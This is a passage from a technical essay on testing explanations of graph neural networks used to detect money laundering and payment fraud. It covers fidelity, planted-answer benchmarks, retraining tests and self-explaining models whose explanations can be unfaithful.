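Such payments are linked by a common owner, since Altman and colleagues specify that one criminal owns or controls every account in a scheme. That criminal plays the same role as H and, like H, is missing from the graph. The IBM data include a register of account owners, but Shahbazi and colleagues used only the type of owner, such as an individual or a corporation. Even the full register might not have been enough to identify the common owner, because the simulated criminals can hide behind shell companies.

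### What else could lower the score

Even with the whole scheme in reach, the model may not have detected it. At the threshold with the best F1 score, IMPROVED caught 70% of illicit payments and BASE 31%. Shahbazi and colleagues do not report whether the sampled payments were among those caught. If a model classified a payment as legitimate, GNNExplainer would look for the edges behind that classification, and there is no reason to expect them to include the laundering scheme.

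The model may also have detected the scheme without relying on the individual payments. Each account's features include the number of payments it made and received and their average amounts. A high count of outgoing payments could be enough to reveal a fan-out. Removing one of those payments from the graph would not change the stored count, so the payment would look unimportant.

Finally, the explainer may have failed, for instance by dropping one of two payments that carried the same evidence. We can't tell from a low overlap which of these happened. Researchers could find out by building a model whose use of the scheme they know in advance, or by removing the scheme's payments and checking whether the model's score changes.

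### Does a match show that the model used the scheme?

The overlap scores alone can't establish Shahbazi and colleagues' conclusion that their best model's predictions are "grounded in genuine relational patterns rather than spurious correlations". They call the overlap "faithfulness", but it is closer to plausibility because it compares the explanation with the planted scheme, not with what the model used to make its predictions. They do not report a fidelity test.

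A faithful explanation can leave out part of a fan-out scheme. Suppose M pays a, b and c, and BASE assesses the payment to a. BASE passes messages only from payer to payee, so it can use payments into M and payments into a. The payment from M to b sends a message only to b. Unless money from b soon comes back to M or a, that payment can't affect the assessment, and a faithful explanation would leave it out.

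Shahbazi and colleagues nevertheless list fan-outs as 100% within reach for BASE and BASE-Large, and GNNExplainer's overlap was 9.7% and 12.3%, compared with less than 1% for random choice. If the models worked as described, GNNExplainer's overlap included payments that had almost no way of influencing the output. Alternatively, the code may differ from the description. The reachable share is the same for the two-layer and three-layer models in every typology, which suggests that they measured it the same way for all three models.

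Random choice is also a weak baseline, because payments in a scheme tend to be close together and an explainer can beat it by favouring payments near the flagged one. Suppose a collector account receives ten laundering payments and five innocent ones, and a model flags one of the ten. A simple rule that picks nine of the other 14 payments into that account at random, without using the model, would find about six of the remaining nine laundering payments, for a Jaccard index of about 47%. That is higher than GNNExplainer's 34.8% for fan-ins, although the rule would do worse on a busier account. Shahbazi and colleagues did not compare GNNExplainer with a rule like this.

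IMPROVED had the highest overlap for every typology, but it combined two-way messages, updated payment descriptions, port features and a new training loss, so the result does not show which of the four changes mattered. Model size is largely ruled out as the reason for the gain, because BASE-Large has the same number of layers and the same width as IMPROVED. The gain is also not clear evidence for keeping the direction of payments, because BASE-Large already had directed payments and IMPROVED could use payments on both sides of an account. Each GNN was trained only once, so part of the difference could be luck.

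### What people at eBay highlighted

An earlier paper, *xFraud* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), compared an explainer with simple rules on real transactions. It trained a GNN to detect fraudulent purchases on eBay, using a graph that links each purchase to its buyer, email address, payment method and shipping address. Two purchases made with the same card, for example, are therefore connected.

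Rao and colleagues used human judgement because nobody knew which edges were the right explanation. They selected 41 purchases, 18 of them fraudulent, along with everything connected to those purchases. Five experts rated how important each node was to the prediction, from 0 to 2. Rao and colleagues then gave each edge the average rating of the two nodes it joined.

They compared these ratings with GNNExplainer and with 13 centrality measures, which score an edge by its position in the graph. Edge betweenness, for example, counts how many of the shortest paths between pairs of nodes pass through an edge, without using the fraud labels or the model. The table shows the share of the experts' top edges that were also among each method's top edges.

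| Method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge betweenness | 0.469 | 0.718 | 0.923 |
| Degree | 0.464 | 0.716 | 0.924 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.445 | 0.692 | 0.921 |
| Random weights | 0.127 | 0.454 | 0.791 |

GNNExplainer agreed with the experts much more often than random weights did, but 11 of the 13 centrality measures did slightly better on the top five edges, though the differences could be chance. GNNExplainer has access to the model, yet it matched human judgement no better than these measures, which ignore the model. Much of its agreement with the experts could therefore come from the shape of the graph.

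The longer lists are less informative, since even random weights reached 0.791 for the top 25. GNNExplainer's top-five score was slightly lower for fraudulent purchases (0.41) than for legitimate ones (0.47).

Rao and colleagues then combined GNNExplainer with edge betweenness, using 21 of the cases to set the weights and the other 20 to test them. They report that the combination consistently beat either method alone, but their figures support this less clearly. On the top five edges, one version scored 0.449, below the 0.455 for betweenness alone, and the other beat betweenness by 0.0001. The clearest gain was on the top ten, where the first version scored 0.811 and betweenness 0.782.

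Human ratings are also an uncertain standard. Agreement between pairs of experts averaged 0.532 and ranged from 0.314 to 0.773, where random ratings would give about 0. The experts could not see information about individual edges, so they rated nodes instead. An edge between two suspicious nodes received a high rating even if the connection itself was unimportant. Rao and colleagues also removed edge direction from GNNExplainer's output because the experts found it hard to take into account, so the experiment can't show whether direction improves explanations.

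One of their examples closely resembles the shop. The model correctly flagged a purchase linked through a warehouse's shipping address to many other buyers. Some of those buyers' purchases were fraudulent, and others appeared legitimate. eBay's fraud team suggested two possible reasons for the mix. Reports of stolen cards often arrive late or never, so some of the "legitimate" purchases may have been fraudulent too. Or fraudsters may have made honest purchases first to make their accounts look trustworthy, though the team would need more evidence to check this. The highlighted links gave the team somewhere to look, but didn't show whether the warehouse had any part in the fraud.

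The full transaction data are private, but eBay has published the rated sample and the results, so other researchers can check the comparison.

### Other tests on real transactions

*GraphFramEx* (2022) also used eBay data, but it scored explainers by fidelity, which requires neither human ratings nor a known answer. Fidelity is better evidence of what caused a prediction than Rao and colleagues' ratings are, but it doesn't measure how much of a fraud an explanation recovers. *GraphFramEx* also warns that artificial datasets often lack complexity, which limits the conclusions researchers can draw from them. GNNExplainer's lead over attention in the IBM simulation may therefore not hold on a real bank's data.

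More recent work is closer to banking but still does not compare explanations with known laundering schemes. *Detecting Fraud in Financial Networks* (2025) applies an explainer labelled causal to Bitcoin transactions. *SEFraud* (2024) describes a system in use at the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and reports that its explanations "align with their business understanding". This is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but they would also align if the bank's analysts and the model had both learned to suspect customers of the same shop.

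No bank seems to have published a test of explainers on laundering cases that investigators have fully reconstructed. Such cases would still be a biased sample, because they include only schemes that somebody uncovered. But interviews and seized phones can identify people like H, which would let researchers count how often the payments an explainer highlights lead towards the organiser.

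## Can the usual tests of explainers detect a misleading explanation?

An explanation can mislead an analyst about the model, for instance by highlighting the chain of transfers when the model relied on purchases at shop S. Even a correct explanation can mislead her about the crime, because learning that the model relied on those purchases may make her suspect the shopkeeper.

The two usual tests, fidelity and overlap with a planted answer, both have known faults, and some newer tests try to fix these by retraining the model.

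### Planted answers the model may not have used

A planted pattern is part of the data, but an explainer is supposed to describe the model. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) warned that the pattern can differ from what the model uses, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) sets out the reasons.

The model may not use the pattern at all. In BA-2Motifs, a common benchmark, each graph contains either a ring or a "house", which is a square with a triangle on top. A GNN can classify every graph correctly by detecting houses and predicting "ring" when there isn't one. The ring then has no effect on the prediction, so an accurate explainer would leave it out and score lower.

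The model may also need only part of the pattern. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) points out that the square or the triangle inside a six-edge house can be enough to predict the class. If a GNN uses only the triangle, a faithful explanation contains three edges and has a 50% overlap with the house. An explainer that highlights the whole house scores 100%, although half of those edges did not affect the prediction.

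A similar problem arises when a graph contains two patterns and either would be enough to predict the label. The model might use just one of them, and the answer key might list the other.

Even a perfect match may be weak evidence for an explainer if a trivial method can also find the pattern. Personalised PageRank ranks nodes by how often a random walk that keeps returning to the target would visit them. It doesn't use the trained model, but *GraphFramEx* found that simple rules like this almost always beat purpose-built explainers on the standard artificial benchmarks. Simple centrality measures did similarly well when compared with the eBay experts' ratings.

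Finally, the GNN may have learned the task badly, in which case a poor match could result from the model rather than the explainer. Faber and colleagues built three replacement benchmarks to avoid these problems, and no explainer they tested did well on all three.

The choice of score can hide further errors. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* reports a case with an AUC of 0.98 but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.51. This can happen when the planted edges are rare. Suppose a graph has 1,000 edges, ten of them planted, and an explainer ranks ten wrong edges first and the ten right ones next. Its AUC is 0.99, even though an analyst who looked at the top ten edges would see only wrong ones. The area under the precision-recall curve, about 0.33, describes this result more fairly. Sun and colleagues used AUC for their DiLink results.

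In an artificial benchmark, the planted pattern is a cause of the outcome because the researcher wrote the rule that turns patterns into labels. Planted laundering schemes are less clear-cut because they mix causes with correlates. An explanation's overlap with the planted pattern reveals causes of the prediction only if other evidence shows that the GNN used the pattern. If the bank's model relied on the shop, the test would reward an explainer that wrongly highlighted the chain of transfers.

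### GraphXAI's attempt at a better answer key

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, tried to improve the answer key. Their GraphXAI library includes a generator, ShapeGGen, that plants many copies of a pattern in one large graph. Each node has at least one copy within one step, and its label is the number of these nearby copies minus one. With two classes, the GNN therefore has to distinguish one nearby copy from two, which is harder than detecting whether a pattern is present. The answer key covers only the copies, or parts of copies, within the model's receptive field.

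When data has several valid explanations, GraphXAI compares the explainer's output with each one and keeps the highest Jaccard index. For example, if either of two chemical groups could make a molecule likely to cause mutations, an explainer gets a perfect score for finding just one. This is fairer, but the explainer also gets a perfect score for finding the group that the model did not use.

Agarwal and colleagues tested eight explainers. On the generated graphs, SubgraphX performed best, with explanations 146% more accurate than those of the other methods. It searches through connected subgraphs and scores each by its average effect on the prediction. All the explainers performed poorly on larger patterns. Average unfaithfulness, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), was 0.75 for houses and about 60% lower for triangles. The test itself may account for part of this failure, because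 each explanation could keep only the top quarter of the nodes, edges or features, and a large pattern may not fit.

ShapeGGen probably doesn't remove the problem of redundant evidence either. Some of each node's features correlate with the label (four of eleven in the basic dataset), so a GNN could learn to rely mainly on those features and make little use of the houses. The answer key marks both the features and the houses as important, so it would be wrong about that GNN.

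Better benchmarks have not produced agreement about which explainer is best. SubgraphX did best on ShapeGGen's graphs, but gradient methods did better on GraphXAI's three sets of real molecules. In *GraphFramEx*, which tested ten real datasets by fidelity, a simple gradient score did best overall. The paper also offered a decision tree for choosing an explainer, but the best method on a new dataset was one that the tree never recommended. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark that needs no planted answers, ranked GNNExplainer third of eight at picking out features for node classification and seventh at picking out edges. It also gave six of the eight a perfect 1.00 for the stability of their edge explanations. Stability is useful, but it doesn't show that an explanation is correct, because an explainer can return the same wrong answer every time.

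### When deletion makes a graph unfamiliar

Fidelity needs no answer key, but deleting edges can leave a graph unlike any in the training data, just as an explainer's mask can.

Suppose every account in the bank's training data has at least 20 payments. The model gives an account with 25 payments a score of 0.9. Someone deletes 20 ordinary purchases, and the score falls to 0.4, so Fid+ is 0.5. The deletion caused the fall, but deleting any other 20 payments might have had the same effect, so the fall does not show that those purchases had made the account look suspicious.

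Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, found signs of this in a GNN trained to recognise toxic molecules. They extracted the fragments that make a molecule toxic and gave them to the GNN. Its internal representations of the fragments were more like those of non-toxic molecules than toxic ones, and it classified the fragments as non-toxic.

They then ran a fidelity test on three artificial explanations. Truth was the planted answer, Random gave each edge a random weight, and Inverse highlighted everything except the planted answer. A sound test should rank Truth first and Inverse last. Truth scored only about 0.5 out of 1 on four of the five datasets with planted answers. Random scored highest on BA-2Motifs, and Inverse scored highest by far on MNISTbin, a dataset of handwritten digits converted into graphs.

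Explanation size may also be part of the reason, along with unfamiliar graphs. The planted answer in MNISTbin covers about 24% of the edges, so Inverse keeps the other 76%. A graph that keeps three-quarters of its edges is likely to get much the same score as the original, whichever edges those are. Comparisons between explanations of different sizes can therefore mislead even when the graphs resemble the model's training data.

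Test results also depend on how edges are removed. Amara and colleagues compared deleting edges with setting their weights to zero, and the top three explainers differed between the two methods on five of six datasets. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* reports that reducing a soft mask to its strongest edges can change the model's label. A soft mask may therefore pass the test even though the reduced subgraph shown to the analyst would fail it.

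Despite these faults, fidelity provides some evidence about what caused the model's prediction, though none about what caused the outcome. It could reveal that an explainer highlighted transfers when the model relied on the shop.

### Removing edges and retraining

GInX-Eval tries to make the changed graphs familiar. It works as follows:

1. Run the explainer on every graph and rank the edges by importance.
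2. Remove the top 10% of the ranked edges from both the training graphs and the test graphs.
3. Continue training the GNN on the reduced training graphs, which is called fine-tuning.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.
5. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on.

If *t* is the fraction of edges removed, the score is

GInX(*t*) = 1 − test accuracy after removing the top *t*

A high score means that the GNN could not learn the task without those edges. A companion score, EdgeRank, gives more credit when accuracy falls early:

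EdgeRank = Σ (1 − *t*) × ( GInX(*t* + 0.1) − GInX(*t*) ), for *t* = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8

A 0.2 fall in accuracy adds 0.2 to EdgeRank if it happens when the first 10% is removed, but only 0.04 if it happens between 80% and 90%.

Amara and colleagues checked the method on graphs that contained either a house or a grid. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell for Truth, Random and Inverse, even though Inverse removes the useless edges first. Fine-tuning removed the effect of unfamiliarity, so Inverse no longer reduced accuracy, but Truth caused a sharp fall once 10% of the edges were gone.

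In the main result, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion, RCExplainer and PGExplainer all did worse than Random, which removed more informative edges. GNNExplainer did about as well as Random and Truth.

That comparison is weaker evidence against the explainers than it seems, because on most datasets Random also did about as well as Truth. A test that barely separates the right answer from a random one can provide little evidence that an explainer is good. Amara and colleagues suggest that informative edges are strongly correlated, so removing a few of them at random causes much of the harm to the GNN's predictions. Real molecules also contained a lot of redundant information. On MUTAG, the GNN was still 85% accurate after half of the edges were removed at random.

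The procedure takes a lot of computation. Testing all 12 explainers and the three artificial explanations at nine levels would take 135 rounds of fine-tuning for one GNN on one dataset. Amara and colleagues do not recommend the procedure for routine use.

In *On Discrepancies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions* (2024), Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues retrained a GNN from scratch and tested it on complete graphs. They did this because removing edges from test graphs can leave shapes that reveal the class, even if the remaining edges would otherwise be uninformative. An explainer has access to the model's prediction when it chooses edges, so its choice can reveal that prediction. This may be why, in *GNNX-BENCH* (2023), GNNs that received only one edge per molecule, chosen by SubgraphX, reached 1.11 times the original accuracy on a mutagenicity dataset. The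 benchmark calls its SubgraphX results unreliable because they came from few graphs.

Rezaei and colleagues retrained a GNN once on the edges an explainer ranked most important and once on those it ranked least important. If the GNN succeeds with the lowest-ranked edges, the explainer must have missed something predictive. If it fails, the result is inconclusive, because training may have gone wrong or the complete test graphs may have differed too much from the training graphs. On MUTAG, accuracy after retraining on very few edges, with stray atoms removed, was 17%. MUTAG has only two classes, so a lack of information should give accuracy closer to 50%. The low score probably came from the difference between the training graphs and the complete test graphs.

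In their tests, GNNExplainer mostly did no better than random choice. PGExplainer found both patterns in BA-2Motifs with one type of GNN but only one with another. When Rezaei and colleagues added a third class, so that a GNN could no longer classify the graphs by recognising a single pattern, PGExplainer also did no better than random choice. They concluded that retraining cannot serve as a general benchmark.

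A more basic problem is that the retrained GNN is a different model. Suppose the bank removes every purchase at S and retrains. The new model can learn to use the transfers instead, and its accuracy may hardly change. GInX-Eval would then rate the purchases as unimportant, although the original model relied on them. Retraining measures how much information about the label the removed edges contain that the remaining edges don't. This is a form of association, so the test doesn't establish what caused the prediction or the outcome.

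### Metrics that disagree about faithfulness

Without retraining, researchers have to decide which changes to the graph count as a fair test. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) showed how much depends on that decision. It fitted seven existing metrics into one framework with two quantities. Sufficiency measures how much the output changes when the explanation stays fixed and the rest of the graph changes, and necessity measures how much the output changes when only the explanation does.

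The same link can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the earlier model where either the shop or the transfer was enough, M2's score stays the same whether we keep only the shop link or remove it. The link is therefore sufficient (Fid− = 0) but not necessary (Fid+ = 0).

Azzolin and colleagues proved the stronger result that two metrics for the *same* quantity can disagree as much as their scale allows. For example, suppose a model flags any account that shops at S unless it also receives a salary. If M1 has no salary and we delete everything except the shop link, the score stays high and the explanation looks sufficient. If we instead keep the shop link and replace the rest of M1's payments with those of an ordinary employee, the score collapses because M1 now receives a salary.

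They also found that common measures of necessity ignore padding. Suppose a one-layer GNN scores an account at the end of a chain of ten payments. The GNN can use only the last payment, and removing that payment lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3.

| Explanation | Fid+ (remove all of it) | Robust Fid+ (remove each edge with probability 0.3) | Remove one edge at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment only | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
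| All ten payments | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Nine of the ten payments in the longer explanation had no effect on the score, but Fid+ and its "robust" version rate the two explanations equally. The last column shows the measure that Azzolin and colleagues propose instead. It removes a fixed number of edges, so including useless ones lowers the rating. In an experiment, they enlarged explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%. Robust Fid+ rose slightly, from 18 to 21, while their measure fell from 54 to 34.

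Padding is especially dangerous with payments because the ten-payment version looks like a complete laundering chain. An analyst would probably prefer it, and its Fid+ score would give her no reason to doubt it.

A perfect faithfulness score may not be useful either. Azzolin and colleagues proved that for injective GNNs, which never confuse two different neighbourhoods, the only perfectly faithful explanation of a node's score is the node's entire receptive field. That explanation is the same whatever the model has learned. Any shorter and more useful explanation has to be somewhat unfaithful, and which kinds of unfaithfulness count depends on the metric.

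All seven metrics concern causes of the prediction. But a bank that reports "92% faithful" tells its regulator very little unless it also states what it changed and how it measured the effect.

### Judging explanations by how well they travel

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) proposes a way to test whether explanations capture causes in the world. It starts from the idea that causal relationships persist when circumstances change, while accidental correlations often don't. The paper assumes that each graph has a causal part, which determines the label, and a spurious part, which varies with the environment. If an explanation has found the causal part, a GNN trained to concentrate on that part should do better on unfamiliar data.

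Their Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) puts this into practice. They divide a dataset into four groups by some property, such as molecular weight. They train an ordinary GNN on one group and run an explainer on it. From the top 30% of nodes in each explanation, they find the connected pattern that occurs most often, then mark every copy of that pattern as important. A new GNN trains on the same group with a penalty for being sensitive to unmarked nodes:

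loss = usual loss + λ × Σ (gradient at each unmarked node)²

Finally, they compare both GNNs on the other groups:

EGS = 100% × ( accuracy with guidance − accuracy without ) / accuracy without

If guidance raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.84, EGS is 5%. The study covered four datasets, four types of GNN and eight explainers, with repeated runs, for a total of 11,200 trained models.

They first used the correct answers as guidance. These answers came from the generator for artificial graphs and from chemical knowledge for molecules. The table summarises eight scores for each dataset, all from one type of GNN.

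| Dataset | Lowest EGS | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle (artificial) | 3.06% | 5.47% | 10.58% |
| Pentagon (artificial) | 0.58% | 3.16% | 7.76% |
| Fluoride-carbonyl (molecules) | 0.33% | 1.87% | 5.04% |
| MUTAG (molecules, larger version) | 0.01% | 4.82% | 10.35% |

All 32 scores are positive, but each is the best of three results, one for each unfamiliar group. If guidance did nothing and the results varied randomly around zero, the best of three would still be positive seven times in eight, or about 28 of the 32 cases. The chance of all 32 being positive would be only about 1.4%, assuming independent results, so guidance probably helps. However, picking the best of three likely exaggerates the size of the gains.

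Zhang and colleagues also filtered the molecules in a way that favoured the idea. They removed every positive example without the expected chemical group and every negative example with it. Among the remaining molecules, the group matched the label perfectly at every molecular weight, and it would have done so even if it had no causal role.

Scores for the explainers were lower and harder to interpret. On MUTAG, most were positive but well below the score for the correct answer, and one gradient method was negative for two of the four groups. On Triangle, many were exactly zero. The most common pattern was often three nodes in a row, which occurs nearly everywhere, so the procedure marked every node as important and the penalty had no effect. Those zeros reflect the pattern-matching step more than the explainers. Correct answers also scored below zero for one type of GNN on two groups of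 fluoride-carbonyl molecules.

The approach is still attractive, as the shop example shows. If the bank trained a model to concentrate on purchases at S and tested it in another city, where mules don't share a favourite shop, its accuracy would probably fall. EGS would therefore penalise an explanation based on the shop, while fidelity and retraining in the same city would not.

However, some correlations hold across groups without being causal. Suppose banks everywhere send back part of the stolen money when a victim complains. Those refunds would predict muling in every city, but they are a consequence of the fraud, and stopping them would only hurt the victims. If H's counterparts in other cities all recruited outside branches of the same chain of shops, purchases at that chain would also predict muling in every city. EGS therefore offers only indirect evidence about causes of the outcome,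 and only to the extent that the changes between groups happen to break the misleading correlations.

An explanation's match with known laundering patterns is almost no evidence of what caused the prediction. A program that ignored the bank's model and always highlighted textbook laundering patterns could score very well. An explainer that correctly reported the model's reliance on the shop would score poorly, and someone reading only the scores would replace the explainer even though the fault was in the model.

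A more direct way to check a metric is to test it on an explanation known to be unfaithful. This is hard with a post-hoc explainer, because nobody knows for sure which edges a trained GNN used. It is easier with self-explaining models. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* that these models can produce explanations unrelated to how they make their predictions.

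## Do models that produce their own explanations avoid the problem?

A post-hoc explainer can be wrong about a model because it is a separate program. Self-explaining models seem to remove that risk by making the explanation a step in the prediction. *Graph Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the usual design in two stages. An extractor first selects a subgraph, and a classifier then makes its prediction from that subgraph:

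*f*(*G*) = *g*( *e*(*G*) )

Here *G* is the whole graph, *e* is the extractor and *g* is the classifier. The extractor gives each node or edge a relevance score between 0 and 1, and the model keeps the highest-scoring ones. Training adjusts the extractor and classifier together, usually with a penalty for large explanations.

Suppose the classifier receives only V → M1 → M2 → X and gives M1 a score of 0.9. The edge M1 → S can't have influenced the classifier because the classifier never received it, so the explanation looks faithful by construction.

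But the extractor did receive that edge. It needs the whole graph to make its selection, so anything in the graph can affect the score by changing that selection.

Early tests gave reason to doubt that self-explaining models avoid the problem. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) compared the explanations of four such models with random subgraphs of the same size. One model used a sparse mask, and the other three compared graphs with stored examples. In the 14 usable comparisons, the random subgraphs did at least as well as the explanations seven times on Fid+ and three times on Fid−. Many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

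A two-part model can fail a fidelity test even though its classifier receives only the explanation. When a researcher feeds the explanation back into the model, the extractor runs again and may select a different explanation from the smaller graph.

### How an irrelevant node can carry the verdict

The 2026 paper by Azzolin and colleagues describes a more basic failure, using graphs of coloured nodes. Each graph contains up to 100 red and blue nodes, joined at random, plus one green node and one violet node with no links. The correct label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red and 0 otherwise, so the green and violet nodes are irrelevant to it.

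Suppose a graph has 28 blue nodes and 20 red ones. A self-explaining model could process it as follows:

1. The extractor compares the numbers of red and blue nodes and finds more blue.
2. It selects the violet node and discards everything else.
3. The classifier receives a single violet node and outputs 1, because it has learned that violet means 1.

If red had been at least as common as blue, the extractor would have selected the green node, and the classifier would have output 0. The model is always right, but its explanation is always useless. Every graph contains a violet node, so its presence can't distinguish this graph from one with the opposite label. The extractor determined the label by comparing how common red and blue were, and the node it selected only passed the result to the classifier.

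The code is also arbitrary. Another model could use green for 1 and violet for 0 and be just as accurate, so the same explanation could come with opposite predictions.

A bank's model could do something similar. Suppose every customer pays a monthly account fee and receives a little interest. The extractor could detect M1's purchases at the shop, then pass the fee to the classifier as a signal for "suspicious". For innocent customers, it would pass on the interest payment instead. The analyst would see the account fee as the reason the model flagged M1. She would probably find that odd, but might not if the signal were an ordinary-looking transfer.

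### What the theorem proves

Azzolin and colleagues proved that this behaviour can be optimal for five families of self-explaining models: GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN. The theorem has four main conditions:

- Each graph has one correct label, φ(*G*), which depends only on the graph.
- The extractor is "hard", meaning that it marks each node as either fully relevant or not relevant.
- The explanation contains at least one node.
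- There is an anchor set, which is a collection of nodes, one for each label, that all appear in every graph.

If *z*(*y*) is the anchor node for label *y*, the extractor and classifier can be

*e*(*G*) = *z*( φ(*G*) ) and *g*( *z*(*y*) ) = *y*

The theorem states that a model built this way achieves the lowest possible average loss over all the graphs it could meet.

SMGNN shows why. With a hard extractor, its loss simplifies to

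loss = classification loss + λ × (nodes in the explanation) / (nodes in the graph)

The example graph has 50 nodes, and λ was 0.4 in the experiments on coloured nodes. Selecting only the violet node gives a classification loss of 0 and a penalty of 0.4 × 1/50, or 0.008. No explanation can have a lower total loss, because one node is the minimum. Showing all 28 blue nodes would be much more informative, but the penalty would be 0.224. The penalty meant to keep explanations readable therefore favours the useless single-node explanation.

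GSAT, LRI and GMT-lin use a different penalty that has the same effect. CAL, which tries to adjust for confounders, has no size penalty, so the useless explanation scores only as well as a good one.

Few payment networks have accounts that appear in every customer's neighbourhood, but an extension of the theorem relaxes that condition. It allows whole subgraphs to serve as signals, and different graphs can contain different ones. For example, a model could use supermarket or petrol payments to signal "suspicious" and phone or electricity bills to signal "innocent", as long as every suspicious customer has at least one such payment and every innocent customer at least one such bill. The model can do at least as well with these signals as with the true explanation if the signals are no larger.

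The theorem shows that a useless explanation can be optimal, but it doesn't show that training will find one. It also doesn't cover models that keep a fixed share of the nodes, such as DIR.

### Which metrics notice?

Azzolin and colleagues also showed that a developer can plant such explanations to hide what a model relies on, usually with little loss of accuracy. Because these planted explanations are known to be unfaithful, they can be used to test faithfulness metrics.

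The experiments used GSAT, SMGNN and DIR on four datasets. The planted explanations were green or violet nodes in the coloured graphs, background patches in images of digits, common atoms in molecules, and punctuation in sentences. Each metric could test up to 50 altered versions of a graph. Sufficiency metrics rejected an explanation if any alteration outside it changed the prediction or made it very uncertain. Necessity metrics rejected an explanation if the prediction stayed the same after the explanation was altered. A perfect metric would reject every planted explanation.

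The table gives the range across the three models.

| Dataset | Fid+ | Fid− | Remove other edges at random | Swap the rest with another graph's | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 15–27% | 12–32% | 0–11% | 0–3% | 48–49% |
| Digits | 38–58% | 65–93% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 4–5% | 21–70% | 70–75% | 99% | 94–97% |
| Sentences | 9–44% | 8–51% | 4–14% | 7–14% | 49–62% |

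Fid+ did worst on MUTAG because the classifier's prediction depends on the planted atoms, so removing them usually changes it. The violet node is likewise a cause of the prediction in a narrow sense, much as oxygen is a cause of every house fire. But an investigator wants to know why this house burned and the one next door didn't, and oxygen can't explain that difference because it was present in both.

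The other metrics fail to flag the green node for different reasons. Removing edges can't change how many nodes are red or blue. The swap test takes the replacement from a graph with the same label, so a blue majority is replaced by another blue majority. Fid− keeps only the green node, which leaves no red or blue nodes. That tie counts as "at least as many red", so the extractor selects green again and the prediction stays at 0.

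EST, the Extension Sufficiency Test, is Azzolin and colleagues' own metric. It keeps the explanation and removes parts of everything else:

EST = the largest change in the prediction over all graphs *G*′ that contain the explanation and lie within *G*

There are too many such graphs to check them all, so the program samples them at random. It keeps each node outside the explanation with probability 0.5, then does the same for the remaining edges. It reports the largest change rather than the average, because an average over many harmless alterations could hide one that matters.

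If the bank's model relied on the shop but its explanation showed the account fee, EST would soon detect the mismatch. The shop purchase stays in an altered graph only if the program keeps both the shop and the payment to it, so about three-quarters of the altered graphs would lack the purchase, and M1's score would fall sharply on those graphs.

Counting tasks are harder, which probably explains why EST rejected only about half of the explanations for coloured nodes. In a graph with 28 blue nodes and 20 red, about 16% of the altered graphs lose their blue majority, so 50 attempts will almost certainly include one, but with 40 blue and 8 red, they almost never will. In one experiment, more attempts raised the rejection rate to about 65%, while the other metrics levelled off at around 17% or less.

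A metric could score well by rejecting every explanation, so Azzolin and colleagues also tested the metrics on explanations that contained all the necessary information, such as every node of the majority colour. The swap test rejected 35% to 93% of these good explanations, which makes its 99% rejection rate on molecules weaker evidence that it can identify bad ones. EST rejected 1% to 7% of them.

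Like other deletion tests, EST can reject a faithful explanation because the altered graphs differ from the model's training data. It also can't detect padding, because an explanation that includes the whole graph leaves nothing to remove.

### The failure in ordinary training

These explanations also appeared without being planted when Azzolin and colleagues trained the models in the normal way, with settings that encouraged short explanations. The table gives average accuracy and rejection rates. The last column describes examples from single training runs, except for GSAT on sentences, where all runs behaved alike.

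| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | What the explanations highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | Green and violet nodes for label 0, nothing for label 1 |
| Coloured nodes | DIR | 98.0% | 70.2% | The violet node for label 0, about one blue node for label 1 |
| Coloured nodes | GSAT | 100% | 59.3% | About one red node or one blue node |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
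| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit and some background |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | Punctuation and words such as "the" |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | The whole sentence |

The same model could give good explanations on one dataset and useless ones on another. SMGNN highlighted emotional words in sentences, as hoped, but highlighted the background in images. Its accuracy was a poor indicator of whether its explanations were good.

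GSAT's explanations for coloured nodes are more misleading. The model had to count all the nodes to answer "more blue than red", but its explanation can be a single blue node, which looks like a sensible reason. In the run that Azzolin and colleagues examined, Fid− rejected only 0.9% of these explanations, while EST rejected 58.7%.

DIR's results depended partly on the share of nodes it was allowed to keep. It normally keeps about half, but here it could keep only 1% in the coloured graphs and 10% in the sentences. Its accuracy fell by only about two points, so it must have encoded the answer in the few nodes it kept. Banks may be tempted to set similarly low limits, because an analyst with hundreds of alerts will want short explanations.

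All four datasets concern whole graphs, whereas a bank usually scores individual accounts. Azzolin and colleagues argue that their findings apply directly to individual nodes, because an extractor can encode the colours of a node's neighbours in the same way, but they did not test this.

### SEFraud at ICBC

Self-explaining models already exist for fraud detection. *SEASONED* (2025) is a model for detecting malicious contracts on blockchains, and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China was using *SEFraud* by 2024.

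SEFraud first runs a GNN over the whole graph. Two small networks then use the results to calculate a weight for each feature and each edge, and a second GNN makes its prediction from the reweighted graph. The weights are the explanation. The training loss is lower when the model's predictions are correct and when reversing the sign of the weights makes those predictions much worse.

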